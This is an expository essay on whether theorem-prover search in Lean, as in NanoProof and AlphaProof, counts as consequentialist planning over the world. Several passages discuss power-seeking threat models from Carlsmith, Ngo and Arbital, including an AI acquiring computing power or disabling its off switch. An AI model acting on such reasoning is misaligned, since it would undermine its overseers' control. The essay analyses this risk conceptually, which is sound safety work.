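# Whether search in a formal proof space counts as planning over real-world outcomes

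## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An automated theorem prover is a program that searches for proofs of mathematical statements. Recent provers pair a language model, which suggests steps, with a *proof assistant*, a program for writing mathematical statements and proofs as code and checking that code mechanically. Most use a proof assistant named Lean. Tan's (2026) MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, outlines their rapid progress. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, Aristotle, built by the company Harmonic, reached gold, and it has since solved some of the open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

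A prover's search resembles planning in the ordinary sense, but none of its steps is about the world. The program starts from a statement, considers several possible next steps, follows some of them far ahead, drops the ones that lead nowhere, and ends with a long chain of steps that reaches the goal. If a person organised a house move this way, we would call it planning. Each of the prover's steps, however, replaces one piece of formal text with another, and whether the replacement is legal does not depend on outside facts such as the weather or the price of electricity.

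Arguments about the risks of advanced AI concern systems that search for actions that bring about preferred states of the world. Whether proof search belongs in that class matters because people cite theorem provers on both sides. Some cite them as highly capable systems that do not plan over outcomes, a possibility that the AI researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in 2021. Others cite them as evidence that powerful search already exists. Both sides cite the same systems, so at least one is probably using the word "planning" loosely.

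### A proof in Lean

Here is a small theorem with a three-line proof, cut down from an example in the tutorial for Lean:

```lean
theorem both (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q := by
  apply And.intro
  · exact hp
  · exact hq
```

The top line is the statement. It introduces two propositions, `p` and `q`, and assumes a proof of each, under the names `hp` and `hq`. After the last single colon comes the thing to prove, `p ∧ q`, which means "p and q". The three lines below are the proof, and each contains a *tactic*, a command that transforms one proof state into another. A *proof state* is the list of goals that remain to prove, each with the hypotheses available for it. In this example `hp` and `hq` are available throughout, and the goals change as follows:

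| After | Goals still open |
|---|---|
| the statement | `p ∧ q` |
| `apply And.intro` | `p` and, separately, `q` |
| `exact hp` | `q` |
| `exact hq` | none |

`And.intro` is the rule that a proof of `p` and a proof of `q` together make a proof of `p ∧ q`. Applying it to the goal `p ∧ q` runs the rule backwards, replacing that goal with two easier ones, `p` and `q`. `exact` then supplies a hypothesis that matches the goal. According to the Lean reference manual, a tactic either fails or succeeds with a list of further goals, and the proof is complete when that list is empty.

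A tactic can also succeed but leave a goal that can't be proved. In the tutorial's example, the goal is `2 + 3 = 5`, which Lean can prove at once by calculation. The tactic `generalize` lets the user replace the 3 with an arbitrary number `x`, which leaves the goal `2 + x = 5`. That is false for every `x` except 3, so it has no proof. Lean still accepts the step, and the problem only appears later, when no tactic can close the remaining goal. This is why *proof search*, the search for a sequence or tree of tactics that leaves no goal open, usually takes more than picking whichever step looks good now.

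Lean does not rely on the tactics being correct. Each tactic builds part of a *proof term*, a full record of the argument in Lean's formal language, and a small component called the *kernel* checks the proof term and accepts or rejects it. Lean's documentation describes the kernel as minimal, meaning that it only checks proof terms. A bug in a tactic can therefore produce a confusing error message but not a false theorem. Lean also has no technical reason to prefer one accepted proof of a statement over another, however clumsy or elegant.

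The AI is added on top of this machinery. Tan describes its basic design as a learned policy that proposes tactics, combined with a procedure that searches through them. He says the setting suits machine learning well because proof states are explicit, the checker's feedback is exact, and large libraries supply lemmas for reuse. He also calls the setting comparatively clean, since someone has usually fixed the statement beforehand and the system only has to find the proof.

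A *closed prover* can only send tactics or proof text to a proof assistant. An *agentic prover* is a general language-model agent that writes formal proofs and can also use tools such as files, a shell (for running typed commands) or web search. Many of the provers of 2026 are agentic, and conclusions about closed provers may well not apply to them.

### What the risk arguments mean by planning

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the most careful description of the kind of system that the arguments concern. Its central hypothesis is that suitably strategic and intelligent agents will by default have reasons to gain and keep power, because power helps with nearly any objective. Carlsmith lists three properties that a system must have for this concern to apply to it.

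One of them, which he calls *advanced capability*, means that the system outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking or persuasion. The other two describe how the system thinks. *Agentic planning* means that the system has objectives, uses models of the world to plan how to achieve them, and carries out those plans. *Strategic awareness* means that those models are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real-world environment.

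Agentic planning is the looser of the two terms. Carlsmith's standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The person uses a model of how actions cause outcomes, and selects actions whose outcomes rate highly by some criterion. An AI system qualifies if its internal process is close enough to this that we can predict its behaviour by supposing it plans the same way. It need not contain an explicit formula for its objective or maximise expected utility. A system that only answers questions can qualify, and its plans can concern only its own workings, such as how to divide its thinking effort over a task. Thermostats and balls rolling downhill don't qualify. Neither does a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request, unless it produces the text to promote some objective of its own.

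Carlsmith counts DeepMind's AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero as agentic planners, although the "world" in their models is a board or a video game. If Go counts, it is hard to see how to exclude theorem proving. AlphaProof follows what Tan calls an AlphaZero-style recipe, and a program that compares sequences of tactics by the proof states they lead to is doing roughly what AlphaZero does with board positions.

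To have strategic awareness, however, a system must plan with models that could be used to answer questions like "what would happen if I had access to more computing power?" about as well as humans can. Carlsmith writes that AlphaGo fails this test because its models cover only the Go board. A prover whose model covers only the proof state fails for the same reason. This matters because the argument for power-seeking depends on what the system's model represents. If nothing in the model represents extra computers or an off switch, planning with that model cannot produce a plan to acquire the computers or disable the switch.

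Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an undated entry on a reference site about AI alignment which Carlsmith believes Yudkowsky wrote, draws a similar distinction. It defines consequentialist reasoning as doing X because one forecasts that X will lead to a preferred outcome Y. (Moral philosophers use "consequentialism" for a theory of right and wrong, but here it describes only how a system chooses.) By this definition, a chess program that searches far ahead is already a consequentialist over a narrow domain. Human intelligence differs in that its chains of prediction cross domains. A person can predict that a chess move will win a game, that the game will win a tournament, and that the prize money will rent a car to drive to the supermarket for milk. A mathematician's theorem might likewise lead to a paper, a job and a mortgage, whereas in a closed prover the chain ends when no proof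 goals are left.

Ngo's account breaks the matter down more finely. Carlsmith names Ngo's analysis, from 2020, as probably the closest to his own. Ngo asks what a system must be able to do before it makes sense to credit it with goals of its own, and answers with six abilities:

- self-awareness: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world;
- planning: it considers a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones;
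- consequentialism: it chooses among those plans by the value of their outcomes;
- scale: its choice responds to effects that are far away or far in the future;
- coherence: the whole system works towards the one plan it judges best;
- flexibility: it adapts the plan when circumstances change.

Each of these six traits comes in degrees, and a system can have a lot of one and little of another. Ngo imagines an AI that is trained on abstract, third-person data and has a highly sophisticated model of the world that does not include itself. A calculator probably has none of the six traits, while a satellite navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent, since it reroutes drivers around traffic. A closed prover has the traits to uneven degrees. It may examine an enormous number of long sequences. Whether it is consequentialist depends on whether a finished proof counts as an "outcome". Proof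 search itself requires neither self-awareness nor scale.

### The broad and the narrow sense

Much of the confusion comes from the word "planning." In computer science, planning in the broad sense means finding a sequence of steps that leads from a starting state to a goal. It requires a description of the starting state, a set of permitted moves, and a test for whether the goal has been reached. The states can represent anything. A route finder plans in this sense, as do a program that solves sliding-tile puzzles and a prover that finds the three lines above.

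Proof search also resembles planning in its method. One standard way to plan is backward chaining, which Arbital describes as starting from the desired outcome, asking what would bring it about, and repeating the question until one reaches something one can do now. A proof by tactics can work similarly. `apply And.intro` replaces the desired conclusion with goals that would suffice for it, and the two `exact` lines close those goals. But the links between steps differ in kind. Buying a ticket usually *causes* a traveller to have a seat, though an overbooked flight can prevent it. Proofs of `p` and `q` together establish `p ∧ q` without causing it to be true, and no event can interfere.

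The risk arguments depend on the narrow sense of planning. *Consequentialist planning* is choosing actions because a model of the world predicts that they lead to preferred outcomes, where "the world" means the physical and social world. Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning falls between the narrow and broad senses, since it refers to models of the world but counts a Go board as a world. So one person can say that AlphaProof obviously plans and another that it obviously doesn't, and both can be using the word correctly.

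The dispute may be more than verbal, because a critic can accept the two senses and still doubt that they stay separate in practice. Arbital raises the worry that optimising anything hard enough may bring in consequentialist reasoning somewhere, and that a sufficiently useful machine may have to choose "on a consequential basis what thoughts to think about". A prover that decides which branch of a proof deserves more computing time is arguably doing that already. Definitions cannot settle whether choosing thoughts by their results is a step towards choosing actions by their results in the world, because that depends on how minds and training work.

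### Four parts of a search

Carlsmith's properties and Ngo's abilities depend on a few components, which one can look for in both a prover and a planner.

The model of consequences is whatever the system uses to work out what would follow from a move. For a planner in the narrow sense, this is a *world model*, which predicts what the system's actions would bring about in the physical and social world. Strategic awareness requires this model to be broad, and self-awareness in Ngo's sense requires it to include the system itself. Some systems choose moves without explicitly predicting their consequences. Arbital uses the word "pseudoconsequentialist" for, among other things, a program that plays Pong by repeating whatever won last time. A language model that writes out a whole proof in one go, without trying alternatives, may be closer to the Pong player than to a chess program.

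The *action space* is the set of moves the system can make. Ngo notes that an agent might consider only restricted types of plan because its training covered no others. A closed prover is restricted more firmly, because its only available moves are tactics or proof text, however it was trained. An agentic prover with a shell is not restricted this way by default.

The goal is what makes one end state better than another. Ngo distinguishes the objective for which designers select a system from any goal the system itself has. Insects, for example, maintain complex societies without understanding what their instincts are for. He also holds that an agent can frame its goals in any concepts it has, including concepts about its own thought processes as well as external outcomes. "Find a proof of this statement" could therefore be a real goal without being about the world.

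Neither list includes models of other agents as a separate item, but strategic awareness requires them. One of Carlsmith's test questions is what would happen if the system tried to stop humans from turning it off, and answering it requires predicting what the humans would do. Even a chess program has to account for its opponent's replies. Proof search in Lean has no opponent to predict, because Lean checks each tactic by fixed rules.

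Coherence, flexibility and advanced capability describe how steadily or how well a system searches, so they are not on this list of parts. A prover and a planner could match on all three while searching over entirely different things.

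## How a closed prover searches for a proof

*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a closed prover small enough to follow from end to end. Kripner and Straka have released its data, code and trained weights, unlike the builders of better-known systems of this type. NanoProof is weak by 2026 standards, but its search closely follows AlphaProof's, so most of what we learn about how it searches for proofs also applies to the stronger system.

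### The decision process

Kripner and Straka set up proving as a decision process, the usual format for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It has four ingredients:

- A state *s* is a proof state, printed as text. The starting state holds only the theorem.
- An action *a* is a Lean tactic, also written as text.
- The transition is whatever Lean does with the tactic. Lean runs *a* in state *s* and returns a list of new states s¹, …, sⁿ, each of which the prover can work on separately.
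- The reward for a finished proof is −d, where d is the depth of the proof tree, meaning the number of tactics on its longest branch.

If a tactic turns state *s* into the states s¹ to sⁿ, the depth of the resulting proof is

```text
d(s) = 1 + max( d(s¹), …, d(sⁿ) )      and d(s) = 1 if the list is empty
```

The preference for short proofs comes entirely from the people who chose this reward, since Lean itself has none.

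The transition is deterministic, so the same tactic in the same state always gives the same result. *Direct Optimization of Generators for Search in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) states this explicitly and adds two end states, one for a completed proof and one for an error. *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (2026) points out that a prover may still pick its tactics at random, even though Lean's response to each is fixed.

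### The actor and the critic

The learned part of NanoProof is a neural network with one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It serves as both an *actor* and a *critic*. The actor takes the printed state as input and writes a tactic. The critic takes the same input and predicts the remaining reward, which is minus the depth of the proof needed from that state onwards. To do this, the critic assigns a probability to each depth from 1 to 64, and the program computes the state's value as minus the average depth. If depths 2 and 4 each get a probability of one half, the value is −3.

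Kripner and Straka first trained the network on 10 billion tokens (fragments of words) of mathematical text and code, then on 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib, the main library of human-written Lean proofs. Each step came with the tactic that a person had used, which trained the actor, and the distance to the end of the proof, which trained the critic.

The system then practised on a pool of about 97,000 statements, and each proof it found became new training data. A scheduler gave less weight to theorems that the prover always proved or had never proved, which concentrated the practice on theorems it could prove only some of the time. This stage took 45 hours on a single machine with eight graphics processors, plus two ordinary ones to run Lean.

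The usual test for such systems is MiniF2F, a set of 488 formalised problems from mathematical olympiads and undergraduate courses, split into validation and test halves. NanoProof proved 50.8% of the test half with sixteen attempts at each problem and a limit of 512 search iterations. It outperformed two earlier provers of the same design, HyperTree Proof Search and ABEL, using roughly 1/90 and 1/7 as much computing, respectively. It is far behind Seed-Prover, a large language model that writes proofs as text and scores 99.6%. Kripner and Straka acknowledge that NanoProof can't handle International Mathematical Olympiad problems. They consider it an open question whether small models with this kind of search could keep up with large language models with equal computing power.

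### One search, step by step

To prove the theorem `P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P` (if P and Q hold, then Q and P hold), for example, the search starts with a tree that contains only this statement, then repeats three phases. *Selection* follows a path from the top of the tree to a state where no tactics have been tried. *Expansion* uses the actor to generate tactics for that state and runs them in Lean. *Backpropagation* passes the critic's estimate for the state back up the path, so that the next selection can use it.

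Suppose that on the first pass the actor proposes `intro h`. This tactic assumes `P ∧ Q` under the name `h` and leaves the goal `Q ∧ P`. On the second pass the search expands that new state. NanoProof samples six tactics at each expansion, often with duplicates, so let us say that four different ones come out: `apply And.intro`, `rw [and_comm]`, `exfalso` and `exact h`. Lean runs them immediately. It rejects `exact h`, because `h` is a proof of `P ∧ Q` and the goal has the two halves the other way round, and the search throws that tactic away. The other three enter the tree. Here is the tree with the steps that could finish the proof already filled in, although the search has not found them yet:

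```text
⊢ P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P
└─ intro h
   └─ h : P ∧ Q ⊢ Q ∧ P
      ├─ apply And.intro
      │  ├─ ⊢ Q ── exact h.2   (closed)
      │  └─ ⊢ P ── exact h.1   (closed)
      ├─ rw [and_comm]
      │  └─ ⊢ P ∧ Q ── exact h   (closed)
      └─ exfalso
         └─ ⊢ False   (hopeless)
```

The sign `⊢` marks what remains to prove, and `h.1` and `h.2` are the two halves of `h`. `rw [and_comm]` swaps the halves of the goal. `exfalso` replaces the goal with `False`, which makes sense when the hypotheses contradict each other. Here they don't, but Lean still accepts the step.

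The search now has to choose where to spend its next pass. For this rule Kripner and Straka refer to the paper on AlphaProof, in which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, print it in full. At each state *s* the search follows the tactic *a* with the highest score:

```text
score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a|s)^(1/τ) · √( Σ_b N(s, b) ) / ( N(s, a) + 1 )

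Q(s, a) = γ^( −V(s, a) − 1 )

c(s) = c_init + log( ( N(s) + c_base + 1 ) / c_base )
```

The first term, Q, estimates how close the tactic brings the proof to completion. V(s, a) is the negative of the current estimate of the number of steps left, counting *a* itself, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. A tactic that finishes the goal at once has V = −1 and so Q = 1. Each further step multiplies Q by γ.

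The rest of the formula is a bonus for tactics that the search has tried less often. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has followed *a* from *s*, and the sum under the root adds up these visits over all the tactics *b* available at *s*. The prior π(a|s) is the probability that the actor gave to the tactic, and the temperature τ flattens the differences between priors. The factor c(s) scales the bonus and grows slowly with N(s), the number of visits to the state. The constants c_init and c_base set its starting value and how fast it grows.

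This example calculation uses NanoProof's constants (γ = 0.98, τ = 200, c_init = 0.001, c_base = 200) and invented statistics. The search has visited the state ten times and continued from it nine times.

| Tactic | Prior π | Visits N | Value V | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `apply And.intro` | 0.5 | 6 | −3 | 0.960 | 0.023 | 0.984 |
| `rw [and_comm]` | 0.2 | 2 | −4 | 0.941 | 0.054 | 0.995 |
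| `exfalso` | 0.1 | 1 | −9 | 0.851 | 0.081 | 0.932 |

The search selects `rw [and_comm]` next. `apply And.intro` has a better estimate but a smaller bonus, because the search has already visited it six times. `exfalso` has the largest bonus, but its estimate is too poor for it to be selected. The priors have little effect at this point. With τ = 200, a prior of 0.5 counts as 0.997 and a prior of 0.1 as 0.989. On these settings, the actor influences the search mainly by determining which tactics enter the tree.

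At the goal `P ∧ Q`, the actor proposes `exact h` and Lean returns an empty list of goals, so the proof is complete, with depth 3. If the goal had stayed open, the search would have passed the critic's estimate back up the path, making it one step worse for each tactic, and updated the values in the table. The actor might also have proposed `rw [and_comm]` a second time, which would have swapped the two halves back. NanoProof discards any tactic that leads back to a goal already on the path, and in one typical run this removed 18% of otherwise valid tactics.

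In practice, a theorem this easy would be proved within the first few passes. A good actor might also find `exact ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`, which supplies both halves at once and reduces the depth to 2.

### Goals that split

Computer scientists call the tree above an *AND-OR tree* because it has two kinds of nodes. A goal is an OR node because it needs only one successful tactic, so another tactic can still prove it after `exfalso` fails. A tactic that leaves several subgoals creates an AND node, where every subgoal needs a proof. After `apply And.intro`, for example, proving `Q` alone does not prove the conjunction.

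Suppose a tactic leaves two subgoals, and the search finds a proof of depth 2 for one and depth 5 for the other. The value of the pair is the lower of −2 and −5, which is −5. The tactic itself adds a step, so the state above it gets −6. The shallower proof could be twice as deep without changing that score.

Hubert and colleagues considered adding up the branches' scores, which would seem more natural and would give −8 here, but chose the minimum because it encourages the prover to split goals into parts of similar difficulty. Under their rule, a split into two branches of depth 4 scores −5 in total, better than the −6 for branches of depths 2 and 5, even though it takes nine tactics instead of eight.

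At an AND node the search must also choose which subgoal to work on. AlphaProof's rule replaces Q with 1 − Q there, gives every subgoal the same prior, and ignores subgoals that already have a proof. If the critic's estimates in the example were exact, the subgoal of depth 2 would have Q = 0.98 and the one of depth 5 would have Q = 0.92, so the search would favour the deeper one. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, compare this to how human mathematicians tackle the hardest part first. Starting with the hard subgoal also avoids wasting effort on the easy one if the hard one turns out to have no proof.

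Some goals can't be proved separately because they share an unknown. To prove 2 ≤ 5, a prover can set out to prove 2 ≤ m and m ≤ 5 without yet choosing the number m. If the search then picks 7 for m while working on 2 ≤ m, the other goal, m ≤ 5, becomes false. NanoProof detects goals that share an unknown and keeps them in one node until the unknown has a value.

A prover can treat the full list of open goals as a single state instead of splitting it, as *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* does. Each tactic then leads to exactly one next state, which contains everything still to prove, and this makes the mathematics simpler. Kripner and Straka prefer to split the list into separate goals. Tactics usually act only on the first goal, so a prover that treats the list as one unit can't get to the last goal until it has closed all the others. A prover that splits the list can work on the goals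 in any order and reuse a result wherever the same goal appears again.

### AlphaProof, the model for NanoProof

Neural provers used tree search with AND and OR nodes before AlphaProof. Kripner and Straka trace the approach to Holophrasm in 2016, and HyperTree Proof Search developed it in 2022. AlphaProof combined it with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, and was trained on a far larger scale. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced AlphaProof as a language model coupled with the AlphaZero algorithm.

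A comparison with NanoProof shows where the scale lies:

| | NanoProof | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Steps from human-written proofs | 258,000 | about 300,000 |
| Formal statements to practise on | about 97,000 | about 80 million |
| MiniF2F test score | 50.8% | 96.3% to 99.6%, depending on computing time |

Both systems learned from about the same number of human proof steps. AlphaProof had about 800 times as many statements to practise on, because DeepMind used a version of its Gemini model to translate about a million ordinary problems into Lean, most of them in many different ways. AlphaProof also used about 63,000 times as much total computing, by Kripner and Straka's rough estimate. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, but the gap in scores seems to come from more practice and computing power rather than a different way of searching.

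AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, which is useful when machine translation has produced a false statement. For the hardest problems, it also uses test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini generates hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, some simpler and some more general, and AlphaProof trains on them before and during its attempt at the original.

At the 2024 Olympiad, experts first translated the problems into Lean by hand. When a problem required an answer as well as a proof, Gemini generated 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted about 99% of the wrong ones for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for a third. AlphaProof then proved three of the six problems after two to three days of this special training on each. AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold.

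According to *Aristotle* (2025), the core of Harmonic's prover Aristotle also combines tree search with a single network that proposes tactics and estimates values. The network can take an informal proof in ordinary language as an additional input.

Lean's responses to AlphaProof's moves are fixed, except that AlphaProof limits the clock time each tactic may take. A slow tactic could therefore in principle succeed on an idle machine and fail on a busy one. Nothing else about the physical world affects the result of a move.

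### What counts as the environment

In reinforcement learning, the environment is whatever responds to the system's actions. For NanoProof and AlphaProof this is Lean, which determines the next state after each tactic. Other researchers place the boundary between system and environment elsewhere.

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, train language models that write a whole proof in one go. Their actions are tactics too, but their state is the text of the proof so far, and the transition does nothing except append the next tactic to that text:

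```text
next state = proof text so far ⊕ next tactic
```

Here ⊕ joins two pieces of text. Lean affects only the reward. If Lean accepts the finished proof, every tactic gets a reward of 1. If Lean rejects it, the tactics before the first error get one fixed reward, and the faulty tactic and all later ones get another.

Suppose a model answers the earlier theorem with `intro h`, then `exact h`, then `exact h.1`. In NanoProof's process, Lean rejects `exact h` immediately, so the mistake never enters the tree and the search tries something else. In Kim and Yun's process, `exact h` leads to a valid next state, which is the same text with one more line. The model continues writing, and only the rewards indicate that the second line was wrong.

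Kim and Yun obtained modest gains from scoring single tactics in this way. One of their models, STP-Lean, improved from 56.7% to 59.2% on MiniF2F with 64 attempts per problem, but its score on ProofNet, a harder benchmark, did not change.

The two descriptions differ in what the model must predict. NanoProof doesn't have to predict what a tactic will do to the goals, because it can run the tactic and see the result. A model that writes a proof without feedback from Lean has to work out how the goals change itself, or its later lines won't fit. Kripner and Straka describe this as coupling a policy with a "world model", though that world is only Lean's list of goals. The formal transition in Kim and Yun's process is trivial to predict and contains none of the mathematics.

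*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) goes further in this direction. Its search tree consists of proof plans in ordinary language, and Lean returns only a number. *Reap* (2026) takes the opposite approach and runs the entire tree search inside Lean, so that a user can call it as if it were a single tactic. If a program used Reap this way, one of its "actions" would contain thousands of moves and all the search used to choose them.

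What counts as the environment is partly the modeller's choice, so we can't tell whether a prover looks ahead just from the definition of its decision process. That depends on what the program computes before it returns an answer.

The choice can also have practical effects. NanoProof communicates with Lean through an interface program, and an early version did not have Lean's kernel check each step. On validation problems, the search found 12 "proofs" that the interface accepted but Lean itself rejects. The interface, including its bugs, was the search's environment. Kripner and Straka repaired the check and now also verify every finished proof directly in Lean.

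### What the search shares with games and route planning

Many route planners estimate the remaining distance, for example as a straight line, to avoid exploring roads that lead the wrong way. A prover's critic guides its search in the same way. Reap's values are explicitly estimates of how much search remains, with a minus sign in front. But a route planner has the whole road map from the start, whereas a prover can only explore steps that the actor has proposed, and it must prove every subgoal that an AND node creates.

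The resemblance to game programs is even closer because AlphaProof's selection rule, its pairing of policy and value, and its training on self-generated experience all come from AlphaZero. One can even read an AND node as the turn of an opponent who picks the subgoal. AlphaZero could generate all its chess practice by playing against itself, since every game starts from the same position. Mathematics has no common starting position, so AlphaProof needed its 80 million statements.

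The programs also differ in what they do with the results of a search. A chess program searches, makes a move that it can't take back, and then searches again from the new position. The prover, as Kripner and Straka remark, does not commit to any intermediate action. Hubert and colleagues explain that AlphaProof keeps one tree for the whole attempt and can return to any part of it at any time, which rules out Chen and Jiang's suggestion that it may use its search to choose a next step and proceed from there. Hubert and colleagues compare theorem proving to a single-player game in a perfectly simulated environment.

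Because the search needs new tactics to try at states it often revisits, the actor in both systems generates more of them for those states. With NanoProof's settings, it generates a second batch after about 47 visits to a state and a third after about 148.

A prover can try thousands of tactics and abandon nearly all of them, using only computing time. This is an important difference from a planner whose trials have real effects. AlphaProof trains its network only on finished proofs and disproofs, not on failed attempts.

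## Writing a real-world plan as a theorem

NanoProof uses the vocabulary of planning to describe proof search as a decision process. Planning can also be described as proof search. Someone who wants a plan can write what they know about the world as axioms, state as a theorem that some course of action reaches the goal, and give the theorem to a prover. If the prover finds a proof, the proof usually contains the plan. This old idea is the strongest reason to think that proving and planning are the same activity.

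### Reading a plan off a proof

Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, developed the idea for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, a wheeled cart with a television camera and a range-finder. It had no arm, so it could move things only by pushing them. His general-purpose prover, QA3, took axioms and a conjecture in first-order logic (the standard logic of "for every" and "there is") and looked for a proof.

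Green described change using the *situation calculus*, a notation John McCarthy introduced. Each fact that can change carries a label for the state of the world in which it holds, so `On(A, B, s)` means that block A is on block B in state s. Actions lead from one state to another, so if S0 is the initial state, `result(stack(A, B), S0)` is the state after the robot stacks A on B.

Take two blocks side by side on a table, with nothing on top of either. Three axioms are enough to plan a tower:

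```text
1.  Clear(A, S0)
2.  Clear(B, S0)
3.  for every s:  if Clear(A, s) and Clear(B, s),
                  then On(A, B, result(stack(A, B), s))

Goal:  ∃s On(A, B, s)
```

The goal means "there is a state in which A is on B". QA3 proves such things by resolution, a method that assumes the opposite of the theorem and derives a contradiction. Green attached an extra slot to each line of the proof, which records what the unknown s has turned into so far:

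| Line | Comes from | Answer slot |
|---|---|---|
| A is not on B in s | the opposite of the goal | s |
| A or B is not clear in s | axiom 3 | result(stack(A, B), s) |
| B is not clear in S0 | axiom 1 | result(stack(A, B), S0) |
| contradiction | axiom 2 | result(stack(A, B), S0) |

The contradiction proves the theorem, and the slot now contains the plan to stack A on B. Longer plans are nested. When Green asked how an object could get from point b to point d by way of c, QA3 returned `push(object1, c, d, push(object1, b, c, s1))`. The inner push happens first, but in this proof QA3 filled in the outer one first, working backwards from the goal as a tactic proof does. The state s is an unknown that several subgoals share, like the number m in 2 ≤ m and m ≤ 5.

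The same program planned how a monkey could reach some bananas by pushing a box under them, climbing onto it and reaching. It also found a seven-move solution to the three-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle from 13 axioms. It accepted only 25 intermediate statements along the way, and the proof needed 13 of them. It also wrote a short program to sort two numbers, by proving that a correctly ordered output exists for every input. Shanahan (1997), in *Event Calculus Planning Revisited*, admired the small gap in Green's account between a problem's logical specification and a working implementation.

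A proof that the goal is reachable does not always contain a usable plan. Green gives the example of a machine at point a whose action i leads to either b or c, with no way to predict which. From b, action j leads to the goal, and from c, action k does. QA3 can prove that the machine can reach the goal, but the answer slot then contains "i then j, or i then k", which doesn't specify which sequence to follow. Green added axioms for a test and a conditional, so that the answer becomes "do i, then look where you are; if at b do j, otherwise do k". He handled missing information in a similar way. If a guide lives at b, the plan can be to go to b, ask for the path to c, and follow whatever path the guide names.

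Looking, asking and branching are what we'd expect of a planner in the ordinary sense, and here they are steps in a proof.

### Planning as satisfiability

Kautz and Selman (1992), in *Planning as Satisfiability*, translated planning into a simpler kind of logic problem. A satisfiability problem, or SAT problem, is a formula built from true-or-false variables, and the task is to find values that make the whole formula true. To plan this way, one fixes the number of steps and creates a variable for every fact at every moment and for every action at every step. For the two blocks and a single step:

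```text
clearA@0  and  clearB@0  and  not onAB@0     the start
stackAB@0  →  clearA@0 and clearB@0          what the action requires
stackAB@0  →  onAB@1                         what the action does
onAB@1  →  onAB@0 or stackAB@0               nothing else puts A on B
onAB@1                                       the goal
```

The goal requires `onAB@1` to be true. Since A was not on B at the start, the fourth line forces `stackAB@0` to be true, so the plan is to stack A on B at step 0. If no values satisfy every line, there is no plan of that length, and the planner tries again with one more step.

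Here the plan comes from a solution to the formula, not from a proof. A proof that the formula has no solution shows that no plan of that length exists. The equivalence with theorem proving is therefore a little looser than in Green's case, although the two searches are closely related.

This line of work is good evidence because of how well it performed. Kautz (2006), in *Deconstructing Planning as Satisfiability*, recalls that in 1992 the idea looked like a way to generate interesting SAT problems rather than a practical way to plan. In 1996 the resulting planner, Satplan, was competitive. In 2000 a version did very poorly in the international planning competition, and many researchers dismissed the earlier success as a fluke. Then in 2004 Satplan won the competition's track for shortest plans by a wide margin.

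The 2004 version used no new encodings. Kautz attributes its performance to harder competition problems, which suited it, and to better SAT solvers. One of the airport problems from that competition became a formula with about 250,000 variables and nearly 14 million clauses. The solvers of 1997 crashed on it or ran for a day without finding an answer. On the same type of machine, a solver from 2001 took 847 seconds and one from 2004 took 13. None of these solvers had built-in knowledge of airports or planning, so they became better at planning by becoming better at solving a logic problem.

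Kautz distinguishes planning from other SAT problems by its regular structure: each changeable fact forms a chain of variables through time, and every action connects to its preconditions and effects in the same pattern. A solver can exploit this regularity in the formula, but the kind of search is the same as for other SAT problems.

### When the block is glued down

Now suppose somebody has glued block A to the table. The proof above is still valid, because every line follows from the earlier lines and the axioms, and a proof assistant would accept it. But when the robot carries out `stack(A, B)`, the gripper slips off and the robot fails to build the tower.

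The fault is in axiom 3, which is false of this table. Adding a condition such as "if A is not glued down" repairs the axiom, but the proof then needs another axiom stating that A is not glued down in S0, which is also false. There is also no natural place to stop adding conditions, since the block might be too heavy, too slippery, or held by a magnet. Philosophers and AI researchers call this the qualification problem.

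Green wrote that "our descriptions of the real world, axiomatic or otherwise, are at best only approximations". His robot pushed objects without gripping them, the floor was uneven, and nobody knew how the weight was distributed inside a box. The robot could sense little beyond whether its bumper was still in contact. The position predicted by his axiom for pushing would therefore usually be somewhat wrong.

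Green's solution was to put the prover inside a loop. The robot makes a plan, pushes the object, backs up, checks where the object has gone against the prediction, and if necessary plans again from the new position. For each predicted fact in the proof, Green introduced a matching "real-world" fact, which the robot tests with its sensors, within a set margin of error. He also noted that a system that checks its results can use simpler and less accurate axioms, and that simpler axioms can lead to shorter proofs.

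AlphaProof needs no such loop after it finishes. Once Lean has accepted a proof, there is nothing left to go and look at.

### Everything that stays the same

The axiom for `stack` describes only what changes when the robot acts. Without further axioms, one cannot prove that everything else stays the same, which is known as the *frame problem*.

Suppose blocks A, B and C are on the table, all clear (with nothing on top of them), and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. One plan is to stack B on C and then A on B. To prove that this works, the prover applies a rule about the effects of stacking to each action. It must also prove that A and B are still clear after the first action, and that B is still on C after the second. None of these three facts follows from that rule. Each needs a *frame axiom*, such as "stacking one block on another leaves every third block where it was". Without such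 axioms, the prover cannot prove that the plan works, even though it does.

The numbers grow quickly. Suppose a model has 100 actions and 1,000 facts that can change, and each action changes 3 of them. Then it needs 300 axioms for the changes and 99,700 for the facts that stay the same:

```text
axioms for changes      100 × 3            =     300
frame axioms            100 × (1,000 − 3)  =  99,700
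```

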